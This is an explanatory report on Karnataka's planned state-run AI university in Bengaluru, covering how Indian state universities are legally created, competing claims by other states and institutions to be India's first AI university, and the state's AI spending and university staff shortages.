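# Karnataka's planned government AI university in Bengaluru

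## What Karnataka plans, and how an Indian state creates a university

Karnataka Artificial Intelligence University (KAIU) is the working name of a public university that the government of Karnataka, a state in southern India, plans to open in Bengaluru, the state capital. Chief Minister DK Shivakumar, who heads the state government, announced it on 14 July 2026 at a Google developers' conference in the city. *Karnataka to set up 1st govt-driven AI varsity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described it as India's first "government sponsored" AI university. On 2 December 2026 the state cabinet approved a bill to create it, with a budget of Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees), according to the Hindi news site Prabhasakshi (2026). The next day, *Karnataka Cabinet approves bills to protect Kannada identity, establish AI varsity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the government plans to build the university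 in phases, using its own money and money from companies and donors. In early December 2026 only the cabinet had approved the bill, so it was not yet law, and KAIU had no students and no power to award degrees.

Indian budgets use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). Indian writers place their commas to match, so 4,77,003 is what most other countries write as 477,003. The largest sums appear in lakh crore, or trillions. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, puts national software exports in the financial year 2024–25 at Rs 18,48,810 crore, or $218.6 billion. At that exchange rate, one crore rupees is about $118,000 and Rs 200 crore is about $24 million.

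### Bengaluru's technology industry

Karnataka is one of India's richer states. *Karnataka Budget Analysis 2026-27*, by PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that studies Indian legislation and budgets, puts its output per head at Rs 4.77 lakh in 2025–26, against Rs 2.51 lakh for India. The state's share of national output rose from 6.6 per cent in the early 1990s to 8.4 per cent in 2021–22, according to *Macro and Fiscal Landscape of the State of Karnataka* (2025), by NITI Aayog, the central government's policy institute. Services make up about 70 per cent of the state's economy. But according to NITI Aayog, they employed only 33.9 per cent of its workers in 2022–23, while farming, forestry and fishing employed 45.8 per cent.

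The software industry accounts for much of this wealth, and Shivakumar pointed to it when announcing the university. He said that Karnataka contributes nearly 40 per cent of India's software exports, and that Bengaluru has over 17,000 startups and "thousands" of global capability centres (GCCs), the offices in which foreign companies do their own engineering, research or business work. Careers360's *Karnataka CM DK Shivakumar announces India’s first government-led AI university* (2026) carried the figures from the Press Trust of India, a news agency. The export and startup figures are reasonably accurate, but the figure for capability centres is not.

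South First reported that the state's 2026–27 budget puts Karnataka's share of India's IT exports slightly higher, at nearly 43 per cent. This official figure comes from the same government, so it is weaker support than an independent count would be. The rupee value of the share also depends on which national total is used. Digital India, a central government programme, puts 2024–25 exports at about Rs 10.64 lakh crore for firms registered with the Software Technology Parks of India, a government-run network. The Reserve Bank's total for the same year is about Rs 18.49 lakh crore. Forty per cent is Rs 4.3 lakh crore of the smaller total and Rs 7.4 lakh crore of the larger.

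Namma KPSC's *Karnataka*, a page for people preparing for civil service exams and a weak source, puts the state's share of India's "software and services exports" at 41 per cent, worth $173 billion. That sum is nearly four-fifths of the Reserve Bank's national total for software alone, so the 41 per cent must refer to services exports of every kind. Some of the round "40 per cent" figures may too. Karnataka is clearly the leading state (the same page puts Maharashtra second, at 16 per cent), but "nearly 40 per cent of software exports" is best read as an approximation, and nobody has stated which total it is a share of.

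Startup India's *States' Startup Ecosystem Ranking*, an official central government assessment, provides a better check on the startup figure. It reports 21,000 startups in the whole of Karnataka. Shivakumar's 17,000 for Bengaluru would be about 81 per cent of them, which is believable because the state's technology firms cluster in the capital. State officials have given lower numbers. The Government of Karnataka's *Karnataka GCC Ecosystem Overview* (2025), an investor slide deck, gives more than 14,000, and the official Ekroop Caur cited over 15,000 in Outlook Business' *Karnataka’s Tier-II and Tier-III Cities Present Youthful Demographics, Says Ekroop Caur*. Growth between counts probably explains some of the difference.

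Bengaluru has hundreds of capability centres, not thousands. An estimate in India Seatrade News places over 40 per cent of India's 1,750 or so centres in the city, or about 700. The state government claims more than 500 centres and 30 per cent of the national market in its slides, and more than 550 centres in the state in its 2026–27 budget. The highest count, over 890 in Bengaluru and 35 per cent of the market, comes from a June 2025 report by the Karnataka Digital Economy Mission and its research partner Zinnov, which South First covered.

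These counts are inconsistent. If 500 centres are 30 per cent of the market, India has about 1,670, but if 890 are 35 per cent, it has about 2,540. The counts presumably cover different things, perhaps companies in one case and separate offices in the other. Even so, 2,000 centres in Bengaluru would exceed the lower national total and make up about four-fifths of the higher one. It would have been accurate to say that Bengaluru has hundreds of centres, which is still the largest concentration in India.

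### The kinds of Indian university

India had 1,368 universities in November 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Goa Public Universities Bill, 2025*, an analysis comparing university laws across states. Indian universities fall into four main kinds.

| Kind | How it comes into being | Who controls it | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Act of Parliament | A chancellor whom the President of India appoints, and the university's own governing bodies | Central government |
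| State public | Act of a state legislature (in a few states, a government notification) | Usually the state's Governor as chancellor, with the state government holding a large say | State government, and students through fees |
| Private | Act of a state legislature | The trust or company that sponsors it | The sponsor, and students through fees |
| Deemed | The University Grants Commission recognises an existing institute as equal to a university | The institute's own trust, society or government sponsor | That sponsor, and students through fees |

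This table does not cover the Indian Institutes of Technology. They are "institutions of national importance", which Parliament sets up under separate laws, and they award their own degrees.

Private universities also need a state act, so an act alone does not make a university public. In December 2022, for example, Karnataka's government agreed to a bill giving university status to six private institutions, four of them in Bengaluru (Parthiban, 2022, *Karnataka cabinet approves bill to grant university status to six institutes*). A university is public if the state, rather than a sponsor, runs it and is responsible for its costs. Whether KAIU is public will depend on the clauses on who governs it, since its planned mix of state, corporate and charitable money does not settle the question.

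The Constitution lets both Parliament and the state legislatures make laws on education, but it gives the states the power to create, regulate and close universities and the central government the power to set standards for higher education. Parliament gave the job of setting standards to the University Grants Commission (UGC) in a 1956 act. The UGC decides, among other things, what qualifications university teachers must have and what names degrees may carry, and it distributes central grants. It has no role in creating a state university or in deciding whether a state should have another one.

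### From cabinet approval to a first degree

Some states let ministers set up a public university by notification, a formal government order. Gujarat allows this, and Maharashtra allows it once both houses of its legislature have passed a resolution. Karnataka requires an act, so its government cannot create KAIU unless the legislature passes one.

The process starts in the cabinet. Cabinet approval commits ministers to a text and lets one of them introduce it, but has no other legal effect. The printed bill comes with a statement of its purpose and a financial memorandum on its cost. Karnataka Legislative Assembly's *The Karnataka State Universities (Amendment) Bill, 2025* (2025) renames Bengaluru City University after the former prime minister Manmohan Singh, and its memorandum is a single sentence stating that the measure involves no extra expenditure. A bill to create a new university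 needs a more detailed memorandum.

The bill goes through both houses of Karnataka's legislature, the directly elected Legislative Assembly and the Legislative Council. This can be quick if the government has the votes. On 9 December 2025, the government press printed a Karnataka bill that quotes the state's rules for appointing vice-chancellors (PRS Legislative Research, 2025). Eight days later, the Council passed a State Universities (Amendment) Bill, apparently the same one, along with ten other bills (Deccan Herald, 2025).

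The bill then needs the assent of the Governor, the state's constitutional head, whom the President of India appoints. The Governor may sign it, send it back or reserve it for the President, so a university bill can stall at this stage. Kerala and West Bengal both passed bills in 2022 to remove the Governor as chancellor of their universities, and PRS Legislative Research cites news reports that the President withheld assent. In April 2025 the Supreme Court treated a group of long-delayed university bills from Tamil Nadu as having received assent. In November 2025, answering a reference from the President, it gave the opinion that the Constitution does not allow such "deemed assent". A state therefore cannot count on a bill becoming law if the Governor does not act on it. However, a bill that only creates a university gives the Governor less reason to object than the Kerala and West Bengal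 bills, which tried to take away one of the Governor's powers.

The university can award degrees once its act is in force, without first getting a licence from the UGC. The UGC's founding act gives this right to any university established by a state act, as well as to central and deemed universities. In practice, the first degrees come years later, because a new university needs staff, rules and courses, and its first students have to complete their studies.

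The first appointment is the vice-chancellor, who runs an Indian university from day to day (the chancellor's role is largely formal, apart from certain powers of appointment and approval). In Karnataka, a search committee normally lists three eminent academics in alphabetical order. The state government forwards the list to the chancellor, who picks one of them with the government's agreement. The chancellor may also ask for a second list if the government agrees, and that list is final.

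New universities skip this process for their first vice-chancellor. For years the legislature wrote the exception into the law separately for each university, including Tumkur, Davanagere and Raichur. A 2020 amendment extended it to any university that joins the state's general universities act, so the state government alone appoints the first vice-chancellor and sets the terms.

The legality of that shortcut is less clear. The UGC's regulations call for a search committee, and the Supreme Court held in 2022, in a case from Gujarat, that vice-chancellors' appointments must follow those regulations and that central law prevails where a state act conflicts with it. Karnataka's legislature is free to make an exception to the state's own procedure, but it cannot override the UGC's regulations. The government's best argument is practical, since a university that does not yet exist has no governing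 bodies to take part in a search. Appointing the vice-chancellor after a proper search would avoid the question.

After the state passes the act, the UGC adds the new university to its list, which employers and other universities consult to check whether a degree is genuine. The university cannot receive central grants until the UGC separately declares it fit for them, which usually takes longer. A university may award only degrees whose titles the UGC has specified, so an AI university would have to teach its subject under an approved title or persuade the UGC to add one.

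KAIU may have a different regulator in future, because a national bill would replace the UGC, and the separate councils for technical and teacher education, with a single commission (PRS Legislative Research, *The Viksit Bharat Shiksha Adhishthan Bill, 2025*). The bill reached Parliament on 15 December 2025 and went to a joint committee the next day (Choudhary and Menon, 2026, *The Viksit Bharat Shiksha Adhishthan Bill, 2025*). The committee was due to adopt its report in July 2026, but according to Shukla (2026), in *VBSA Bill*, it was asking for more time in August. The UGC's rules apply until such a bill passes.

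### A general act or a separate one

Karnataka can write the law for a new university in two ways. One is to amend the Karnataka State Universities Act, 2000, which covers most of its state universities. The clause for Bengaluru City University, for example, names a headquarters and lists, by constituency, the part of the city the university serves. Further clauses transfer the colleges in that area from the older Bengaluru University. These provisions suit an affiliating university, which examines and awards degrees to the students of many separate colleges, but they have little bearing on a specialised university with a single campus.

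A university that joins the general act also adopts its existing system of government. The Governor is chancellor and can order inspections. An executive council writes the university's detailed rules, called statutes, which the chancellor must approve.

Alternatively, the state could pass a separate act for KAIU. The Karnataka State Rural Development and Panchayat Raj University, which specialises in village government and development, has its own act. In November 2024 the state cabinet agreed to amend that act so that the Chief Minister would replace the Governor as chancellor, according to Lokmat Times' *K’taka govt replaces Guv with CM as university chancellor* (2024). An act for KAIU could give companies and donors seats on the governing body, or set out a different way of choosing the vice-chancellor, as long as the result met UGC standards. It would also have to set out everything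 that a university under the general act inherits, from the chancellor's powers to the procedure for making statutes. The 2020 exception for first vice-chancellors would apply only if the drafters included it again.

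## Before July 2026: earlier AI universities and the claim to be India's first

Karnataka was at least the fourth Indian state to promise an AI university. Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana had each announced one before July 2026, and politicians in Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh had already called theirs the first in India. A central government institute had also agreed to build a campus for AI and quantum computing. These plans have moved slowly, so the first state to announce a university may not be the first to open one. Two existing universities also have some claim to being first, and both were teaching years before Shivakumar's speech.

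### Universities that were already open

In 2020 the neighbouring state of Kerala founded a public university specialising in technology, the Kerala University of Digital Sciences, Innovation and Technology (Digital University Kerala). Its British partner, the University of Edinburgh (2024), describes it as India's first "on-campus digital university". In July 2024, at a conference in Kochi, the partners announced a Centre for Artificial Intelligence at Kerala's Digital Science Park. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was to take part. The centre would work on robotics and generative AI, drawing on Digital University Kerala's experience with AI chips.

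AI is only one of the subjects at the park. Oxford works with the same university on cyber security, and Manchester leads on graphene, a form of carbon useful in electronics. Kerala therefore has a public university that works on AI but is not dedicated to it. It is still the closest precedent for Karnataka's plan, because a state government founded it for a single broad field of technology.

Universal AI University, a private institution at Karjat near Mumbai, was the first to put AI in its name. It grew out of a business school, opened under its present name in 2023 and advertised itself as India's first AI university. Like other private universities, it was established under a state act. It teaches management and other subjects alongside AI, and a sceptic could say that its name exaggerates what the courses offer. Even so, Karnataka could not call KAIU "India's first AI university" without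 a qualifying word such as "government".

### State plans that came before Karnataka's

Maharashtra announced the earliest of the government projects. At the start of February 2025, its information technology minister, Ashish Shelar, said the state had formed a task force to establish the country's first AI university (Pol, 2025, *Maharashtra Forms Task Force To Establish India's First Artificial Intelligence University*). Shelar tied the plan to the election manifesto of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which leads the state government (Careers360, 2025, *Task force formed to set up AI university in Maharashtra*).

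The senior civil servant in the state's IT department chaired the 22-member task force. Deccan Chronicle's *22-member Task Force set up to Start India’s First AI University* mentions members from NASSCOM, the software industry's trade body, and from "IIT Powai and IIT Mumbai". Both names presumably refer to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which is in Powai, a suburb of Mumbai.

No bill or cabinet decision seems to have followed. Maharashtra has since found another way to fund the same subjects. In October 2026 it launched CM-SRISTHI, a five-year scheme for research in AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and robotics (Mhamunkar, 2026, *Maharashtra Launches ‘CM-SRISTHI’ Scheme To Boost AI, Quantum Computing, Semiconductors*). Public universities will open Schools of Technology, and major institutions will host specialised research units called centres of excellence. Maharashtra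 may still want a separate AI university, but existing universities already have staff and the right to award degrees, so the scheme could produce graduates sooner than a new institution.

Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka's neighbour to the east, has twice announced a "first" of this kind, with different partners. In June 2025 the state signed a memorandum of understanding with the American AI chipmaker NVIDIA to support an AI university. Business Standard's *Andhra Pradesh government and Nvidia sign MoU to power AI University* describes the university as "proposed". NE Herald reported that Chief Minister N Chandrababu Naidu called it India's first AI university.

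NVIDIA agreed to help the state choose research centres and work out what computing equipment the university needed, according to South First's *Andhra and NVIDIA sign MoU to power India’s AI Future*. The two sides also planned to train 10,000 engineering students and bring 500 startups into NVIDIA's support programme for young companies. The reported terms are fairly modest and do not include a promise by NVIDIA to pay for a campus or employ teachers. NVIDIA also sells AI hardware, so it has a commercial interest in advising the university on what to buy.

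In January 2026 Andhra Pradesh set an opening date for its AI university. Bizz Buzz's *Andhra Pradesh partners with NVIDIA to set up India’s first AI university* (2026) said that it would begin operations in February. Channeliam's *Andhra Pradesh to Open First AI University* (2026) gave the date as 19 February and attributed the announcement to Katamaneni Bhaskar, the head of the state's IT department. The Channeliam report mentions a specialised curriculum and advanced computing, but no vice-chancellor, list of courses or admissions procedure, all of which a university three weeks from opening would normally have. No report of an opening appears to have followed.

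Telangana's plan is harder to classify. On 1 December 2025 its IT minister, D Sridhar Babu, said an AI University would launch in Hyderabad within two months, with technical help from some of the world's top universities, according to Siasat's *AI University to begin operations in 2 months*. Deccan Chronicle's *AI University to Begin Operations in 2 Months* also reported that it would give advanced training to working software engineers and to students finishing their studies. That sounds more like a training centre than a university for first degrees. A training centre needs no act of the legislature, so Telangana could have opened one quickly and called it a university, but it is unclear whether it did. Without an act or UGC recognition, the centre would not legally be a university.

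### The quantum and AI campus in Amaravati

Andhra Pradesh began its second project on 20 February 2026, the day after the NVIDIA university was due to open. At the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the state signed a memorandum with the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT), a training and examining body under the central government's IT ministry. Digital India's *NIELIT to Establish India’s First Dedicated Quantum & AI University Campus* (2026) is the official notice. The site is again Amaravati, the new capital that the state is building.

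The NIELIT campus may have replaced or absorbed the NVIDIA university. The same state promised both for the same city, and the NIELIT agreement came just when the earlier plan should have produced something. Neither government appears to have explained how the two projects are related, so they could reasonably be counted as one planned AI university or two.

NIELIT does not need a new law for its Amaravati campus because the campus will come under the institute's existing status as a deemed university, according to Construction World's *NIELIT to Set Up India's First Quantum and AI Campus in Amaravati*. Careers360's *AP govt signs agreement with NIELIT* lists the institute's main campus in Ropar, Punjab, and 11 others. Its headline calls Amaravati the institute's first campus in South India, although the list includes Calicut, in Kerala.

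By August, a sub-committee of the state cabinet had agreed to lease NIELIT 10 acres for 30 years, with an option for 30 more, according to ETV Bharat's *India's First Quantum, AI University In Amaravati To Start Functioning* (2026). NIELIT had asked for 19 acres. Later that month the capital's development authority, chaired by Naidu, approved an 8.5-acre campus that would cost Rs 730.7 crore (about $86 million) over five years.

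In August, the Amaravati campus had land and a state authority's approval, but its central government funding was still only a request. The summary at the top of Rediff's *NIELIT To Establish Quantum And AI University In Amaravati* (2026) says the university "will receive" the full sum from the central government, while the agency report underneath says only that the project is "proposed to be fully funded" by a grant from the IT ministry. The agency report's wording is safer, as the ministry may or may not have granted the money since.

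According to Gupta (2026), in *Amaravati to get India’s first dedicated Quantum, AI University campus by NIELIT*, NIELIT expects to train about 8,250 people in the first five years. Only 1,650 of them would take formal degrees, and the other 6,600 would take skilling and certificate courses. Annual intake would reach about 3,913 by the fifth year, nearly half of the five-year total, so intake would be smaller in the early years.

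The courses would run from diplomas to doctorates and cover quantum computing, AI, data science, chip design and semiconductor manufacturing. Plans for the permanent campus include a research building of about 120,000 square feet, with cleanrooms and cryogenic equipment for keeping quantum devices very cold. KAIU's Rs 200 crore is little more than a quarter of the NIELIT figure, but much of the NIELIT cost is probably for facilities that a university teaching only AI would not need. The two sums may also cover different numbers of years.

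Teaching was due to start in September 2026 in borrowed rooms at Acharya Nagarjuna University in Guntur, near Amaravati, but it may have started late. In *క్వాంటం విప్లవానికి అమరావతి వేదిక!* (2026), an opinion piece in the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy on 27 November, Neerukonda Prasad writes that short certificate courses and online training will begin within three months. An opinion piece is weak evidence, and degree classes could have begun separately. But there seems to be no report that they did, and Prasad, who praises the project throughout, had every reason to mention students already in class.

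### Other claims and newer rivals

Tamil Nadu's higher education department is also preparing a university, for AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, climate technology and space technology, according to a report of 15 September in the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). Tamil Nadu announced its plan after Karnataka did, but its university could open first. Because that university would cover five fields, Karnataka could easily reply that only KAIU is devoted to AI.

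Other institutions have used "first" for much smaller changes. Chaudhary Charan Singh University, a state university in Meerut, Uttar Pradesh, is working with Google Cloud and the central government's skills ministry on ways to modernise vocational training. ChannelDrive's headline, *Google, CCSU Set to Establish India’s First AI-Enabled University*, makes this sound like a new institution. In September 2026 KL Deemed to be University, a private institution in Andhra Pradesh, announced the "Nation's First Agentic AI Campus" with a training company from the HCL technology group (Odisha Diary, *KL Deemed to be University Launches Nation’s First Agentic AI Campus*, 2026). "Agentic" AI carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Both projects add AI to an existing university, so neither is a rival to KAIU.

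The table lists the projects that do bear on Karnataka's claim.

| Project | Owner and legal form | Partners | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital University Kerala | Kerala; state public university | Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, for an AI centre | Founded 2020; AI centre announced July 2024 | Open; AI is one of several subjects |
| Universal AI University, Karjat | Private university | None needed | Opened under this name in 2023 | Open; teaches AI and other subjects |
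| Maharashtra AI university | Maharashtra; legal form not settled | Industry and academic members of a task force | Announced February 2025 | Announced; no sign of a bill |
| Andhra Pradesh AI university | Andhra Pradesh; legal form unclear | NVIDIA | Memorandum of June 2025 | Announced; missed or unreported opening in February 2026 |
| Telangana AI University | Telangana; legal form unclear | Universities abroad | Launch promised December 2025 | Announced; opening unconfirmed |
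| NIELIT Amaravati campus | Central government; part of a deemed university | Andhra Pradesh | Memorandum of 20 February 2026 | State approval and land; central grant proposed; start of teaching unconfirmed |
| KAIU | Karnataka; planned state public university | Companies and donors | Announced 14 July 2026 | Cabinet has approved a bill; not enacted |
| Tamil Nadu technology university | Tamil Nadu; legal form unclear | None known | Reported September 2026 | In preparation |

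### Whether KAIU would be the first

News outlets worded Karnataka's claim differently. Hindustan Times used "government sponsored" in its summary of the July speech and "govt-driven" in its headline. ThePrint's *Karnataka CM Shivakumar announces India’s first govt-driven AI University* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, used "government-driven", while Careers360 used "government-led". Rao (2026), in *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres*, wrote of India's first "public" AI university. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) used *sarkari*, the ordinary Hindi word for anything belonging to the government.

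These terms mean different things. A government can drive or lead a project that someone else owns, so "government-driven" and "government-led" would fit almost every state plan in the table, including Maharashtra's. "Government-sponsored" suggests that the state pays, which is only partly true of KAIU. Hindustan Times reported in December that it would also get money from industry partnerships, philanthropy, research sponsorship and corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending, which Indian law requires of larger companies. "Public", meaning that the state itself runs the university, is the most useful term and the hardest to satisfy.

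If being first means announcing first, Karnataka's claim is false under any of these words. Maharashtra's government announced its university 17 months earlier, and Andhra Pradesh's did so 13 months earlier. The central government had also signed for its Amaravati campus almost five months before the speech. Karnataka's supporters could fairly answer that a neighbour's announcement doesn't count if the neighbour then did little to build the university, but in July 2026 Karnataka had also only made an announcement.

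The claim is stronger if it is about legislation. No other state government is known to have taken an AI university bill through its cabinet, as Karnataka did on 2 December. If Karnataka's legislature passes the bill and the Governor signs it, KAIU will probably be the first state public university that an Indian legislature has created specifically for AI. Each of those qualifications is necessary because Universal AI University has an act but is private, Kerala's university is public but covers more than AI, and NIELIT's campus belongs to the central government and did not need an act. Maharashtra or Tamil Nadu could still create one first, although neither seems close.

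Another institution could well start teaching before KAIU. NIELIT already has the power to award degrees, a partner with spare classrooms and a start date that has passed, whereas KAIU needs an act, a vice-chancellor and teachers. Karnataka could correctly reply that a campus for quantum computing and semiconductors is not an AI university, and that a new campus of a deemed university is not a new university. Those points would preserve its claim to be first, but they will matter much less to a student who wants an AI degree from a public institution, particularly as ordinary engineering colleges have taught the subject for years.

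Karnataka can accurately claim only that KAIU is on course to be India's first state public university devoted to AI. Shivakumar's claim in July was still a forecast in early December.

### The university in Abu Dhabi

The government of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, has already built an AI university. It announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in October 2019, and the first students began classes in January 2021. The university admitted only master's and doctoral students until 2025, when it added undergraduates. Starting with graduate students let it begin research with a small staff and open without first building a campus for thousands of school-leavers.

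The government of Abu Dhabi funds the university, which has offered its graduate students full scholarships. The university put much of its effort into hiring. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon, a leading computer science university. By 2025 the university had roughly a hundred faculty members for several hundred students. Its researchers have helped build language models that anyone can download, including the Arabic model Jais.

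CSRankings, a website that compares computer science departments by their papers at selective conferences, has ranked the university among the world's top 20 for AI, and more recently in the top ten. That is remarkable for such a young institution, but the method favors new universities with money. CSRankings credits professors' past papers to their current employer, so a university can rise quickly by hiring researchers who have already published a lot. The ranking is therefore good evidence that Abu Dhabi attracted productive researchers, but weaker evidence of how much research they have done since arriving, and it does not measure teaching.

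Karnataka could follow Abu Dhabi in starting with professors and graduate students and adding large undergraduate classes later, but it would find the hiring harder. Abu Dhabi's oil-rich government could pay to recruit worldwide, while KAIU will have to follow the UGC's rules on teachers' qualifications and compete for staff with Bengaluru's technology companies. NIELIT's plan for Amaravati, with four in five learners on short courses, needs fewer researchers and would reach more people for the same money. The result would be closer to a large training centre than to the university in Abu Dhabi.

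## Before July 2026: Karnataka's AI spending and the state of its public universities

When Shivakumar announced KAIU, Karnataka was already funding AI research and training through small grants to existing institutions. Its public universities had about 3,000 vacant teaching posts, and Shivakumar had led a review of whether to close or merge nine of the newest universities. The grants raise the question of whether the state needs a university to teach AI. The condition of the existing universities is the best guide to how a new one would fare.

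### AI in the 2026–27 budget

On 6 March 2026, Siddaramaiah, then Chief Minister, presented a state budget whose most ambitious AI project was a campus in Bengaluru called the Bangalore Robotics and AI Innovation Zone. The AI and Robotics Technology Park, which operates under the Indian Institute of Science, was to set it up within the year, with India's space agency and the state's electronics corporation as partners, according to ThePrint's *Siddaramaiah gives push for AI in Karnataka Budget* (2026). The article gives no cost. Because the Indian Institute of Science is one of the country's strongest research universities, the campus could become a useful partner for KAIU or compete with it for researchers.

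The budget also included Rs 16 crore for two centres of excellence in Bengaluru and Rs 5 crore for one at the Indian Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Raichur, in the north of the state. Another Rs 4 crore was for developing a surgical robot, and Rs 10 crore was to start a five-year quantum technology plan that includes training specialists.

In July the cabinet approved Rs 12 crore over five years for one of these projects, the AI centre at IIIT Raichur, which is more than twice the budget figure (The News Minute, *Karnataka Cabinet clears Rs 12 crore AI Centre at IIIT Raichur*). The extra Rs 7 crore comes from the Local Economy Accelerator Programme (LEAP), a Rs 1,000 crore scheme for startups outside Bengaluru.

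The same may have happened with the Bengaluru centres. In April the cabinet approved a centre for AI in biotechnology at the city's Institute of Bioinformatics and Applied Biotechnology. Indian Infrastructure's *Karnataka cabinet approves AI-CoE at Electronics City in Bengaluru* puts the outlay at Rs 20 crore over four years. The institute was a partner in the budget's two centres, so this is probably one of them. It alone would cost more than the budget provided for both, though the Rs 20 crore may include money from partners.

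LEAP was already funding a centre for quantum AI and computing. The cabinet approved the centre in November 2025, with the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad's research park as partner, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka okays Rs 36-cr CoEs in Quantum AI, Defence Tech*.

Government colleges get the smallest share. In June 2026 the state approved 50 AI laboratories for them, to give students in smaller cities practical training in AI, machine learning and data science. The Pioneer's *Karnataka approves 50 AI labs in Govt colleges* gives the cost as Rs 10 crore, with Rs 6.29 crore due in the first year. That averages Rs 20 lakh (about $24,000) per laboratory, enough for a room of good computers but not for the specialised hardware that AI research uses. The central government's AI mission is a partner and may add funding.

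| Measure | Where | Outlay | Stage reached by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum AI centre | Dharwad | Rs 18 crore over five years | Cabinet approval, November 2025 |
| Robotics and AI campus | Bengaluru | No sum reported | Budget announcement, March 2026 |
| Centre for AI in biotechnology | Bengaluru | Rs 20 crore over four years | Cabinet approval, April 2026 |
| 50 AI laboratories | Government colleges across the state | Rs 10 crore, of which Rs 6.29 crore in the first year | State approval, June 2026 |
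| AI centre at IIIT Raichur | Raichur | Rs 12 crore over five years | Cabinet approval, July 2026 |

The four measures with a known cost total Rs 60 crore over up to five years. KAIU's Rs 200 crore is more than three times that. Lokmat Times reported that the state had also budgeted Rs 65 crore, more than for the four measures combined, for Kaveri 3.0, an AI-based system for registering property.

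### What a university would add

The Raichur centre is to offer much of what people might want from an AI university without being one, including AI laboratories, advanced computing equipment, workshops for building prototypes, training programmes and support for startups. It will serve the 13 districts of northern Karnataka and work on AI for farming, healthcare, education, small businesses and government. A new public company will run the centre, which is supposed to support itself after the first two phases.

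A centre of this kind cannot award degrees. Its trainees may learn as much about a particular tool as university students would, but a certificate does not qualify them for a master's course, a doctorate or a government job that requires a degree. A university can also set its own syllabus and examinations and create permanent professorships, whereas a centre with a five-year grant will find it hard to offer careers. The difference matters most for doctoral students, who need a supervisor for several years and will become the next generation of teachers.

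Karnataka has other ways to provide degrees, however. The institutes in Raichur and Dharwad and the Indian Institute of Science already award them, although the state government controls none of the three. It does control Visvesvaraya Technological University (VTU), which awards the degrees of most of the state's engineering colleges. The March budget also provided for 15 new courses, some in AI and machine learning, at 11 government polytechnics and an engineering college. *Karnataka to Enact Rohith Vemula Act, Revamp Higher Education* (2026), an IANS news report, lists them.

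KAIU is therefore justified only if it would do better research, or change its courses faster, than VTU could with the same money. That is plausible, since VTU has to set a common standard for many colleges. But the advantage depends on KAIU having permanent professors, and Karnataka's universities have too few.

### The change of Chief Minister

The AI measures reported from the March budget did not include a university. Siddaramaiah resigned on 28 May 2026, and two days later the ruling Congress party's legislators elected Shivakumar, the Deputy Chief Minister, as their leader (Outlook India). He took office as Chief Minister on 3 June, according to News On AIR's *D K Shivakumar Sworn In as 25th Karnataka Chief Minister* (2026).

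Most AI policy stayed the same. Priyank Kharge remained the minister for information technology, and the new cabinet went ahead with the Raichur centre from Siddaramaiah's budget and increased its funding. Shivakumar's additions were in education. On 8 July he said the government was considering an AI university, which he called "a new idea" (Careers360, *Karnataka considering setting up AI university, seeks industry suggestions*, 2026). On 15 August he promised AI lessons in every school from Class 6, when pupils are about 11 (The Pioneer, *CM Shivkumar announces AI education programme for schools in Karnataka*).

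KAIU thus appears to be Shivakumar's own project, which gives it a powerful sponsor. The government announced the university about five weeks after he took office, and that year's budget had not provided for one.

### Empty posts

In March 2026 the then higher education minister, MC Sudhakar, told the legislature that about 3,000 teaching posts and 6,000 other posts were vacant. Nearly 70 per cent of posts in the state's 32 public universities were unfilled, according to Organiser's *Karnataka: UGC rules violated in faculty recruitment in universities* (2026). Organiser is a weekly sympathetic to the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and has a motive to embarrass a Congress government, but the figures come from the government's reply.

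They are also consistent with earlier figures. When the BJP was in power, its minister reported that 2,266 of 4,158 teaching posts and 5,138 of 8,447 other posts were vacant in 23 universities (The Hindu). Together, these vacancies made up 59 per cent of all posts. In June 2024 South First put the vacancy rate for teachers at 62 per cent and found that every major university lacked at least half its teaching staff. Both parties let the shortage continue, and it has become worse under Congress.

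Temporary teachers keep the classes going. In March, 391 of the University of Mysore's 571 authorised teaching posts were vacant, or about 68 per cent. The number of guest lecturers there equalled 70 per cent of authorised posts, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka universities rely heavily on guest lecturers amid faculty shortage* (2026), so the university had roughly one guest lecturer for every vacancy. The newspaper reported that Kuvempu University had 157 per cent more guest lecturers than authorised posts, or more than two and a half for each post.

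A university without enough permanent staff can teach undergraduates, though not very well. It cannot build a research department, because UGC rules allow only permanent staff to supervise doctoral students. KAIU could hire engineers from Bengaluru's companies as part-time lecturers, and they might teach current methods better than many professors would, but it would still need permanent academics in order to award doctorates.

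By early 2026, the state had cleared only 59 teaching posts at three universities, about 2 per cent of the vacancies, including 20 at Bangalore University. In its March budget, the state reported approval for 2,000 teaching posts in government colleges and polytechnics, and said it would "rationalise" another 1,000 in public universities and fill them in phases. Rationalising usually means moving or abolishing some posts before hiring for the rest.

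In November the new higher education minister, Basavaraj Rayareddy, promised to add 1,000 professors' posts to the earlier 1,000 and to fill them all soon. He was responding to a petition from guest lecturers in Kalaburagi and said there were no obstacles to recruitment, according to the Kannada newspaper Sanjevani (2026). Even 2,000 appointments would leave about a third of the 3,000 teaching vacancies unfilled, and Rayareddy does not seem to have given a date.

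The government blames the delay mainly on a dispute over caste quotas. India reserves a share of public jobs for the Scheduled Castes, a group of historically excluded communities, and Karnataka had to decide how to divide that share among them. Deputy Chief Minister G Parameshwara said in June that the state had settled the matter and could now recruit for 72,000 posts across all departments (Prokerala, *Karnataka to issue recruitment notifications for 72,000 govt posts*, 2026). Sudhakar gave another reason in March, admitting that many universities had broken UGC rules and the state's own quota rules when hiring, which led to court cases.

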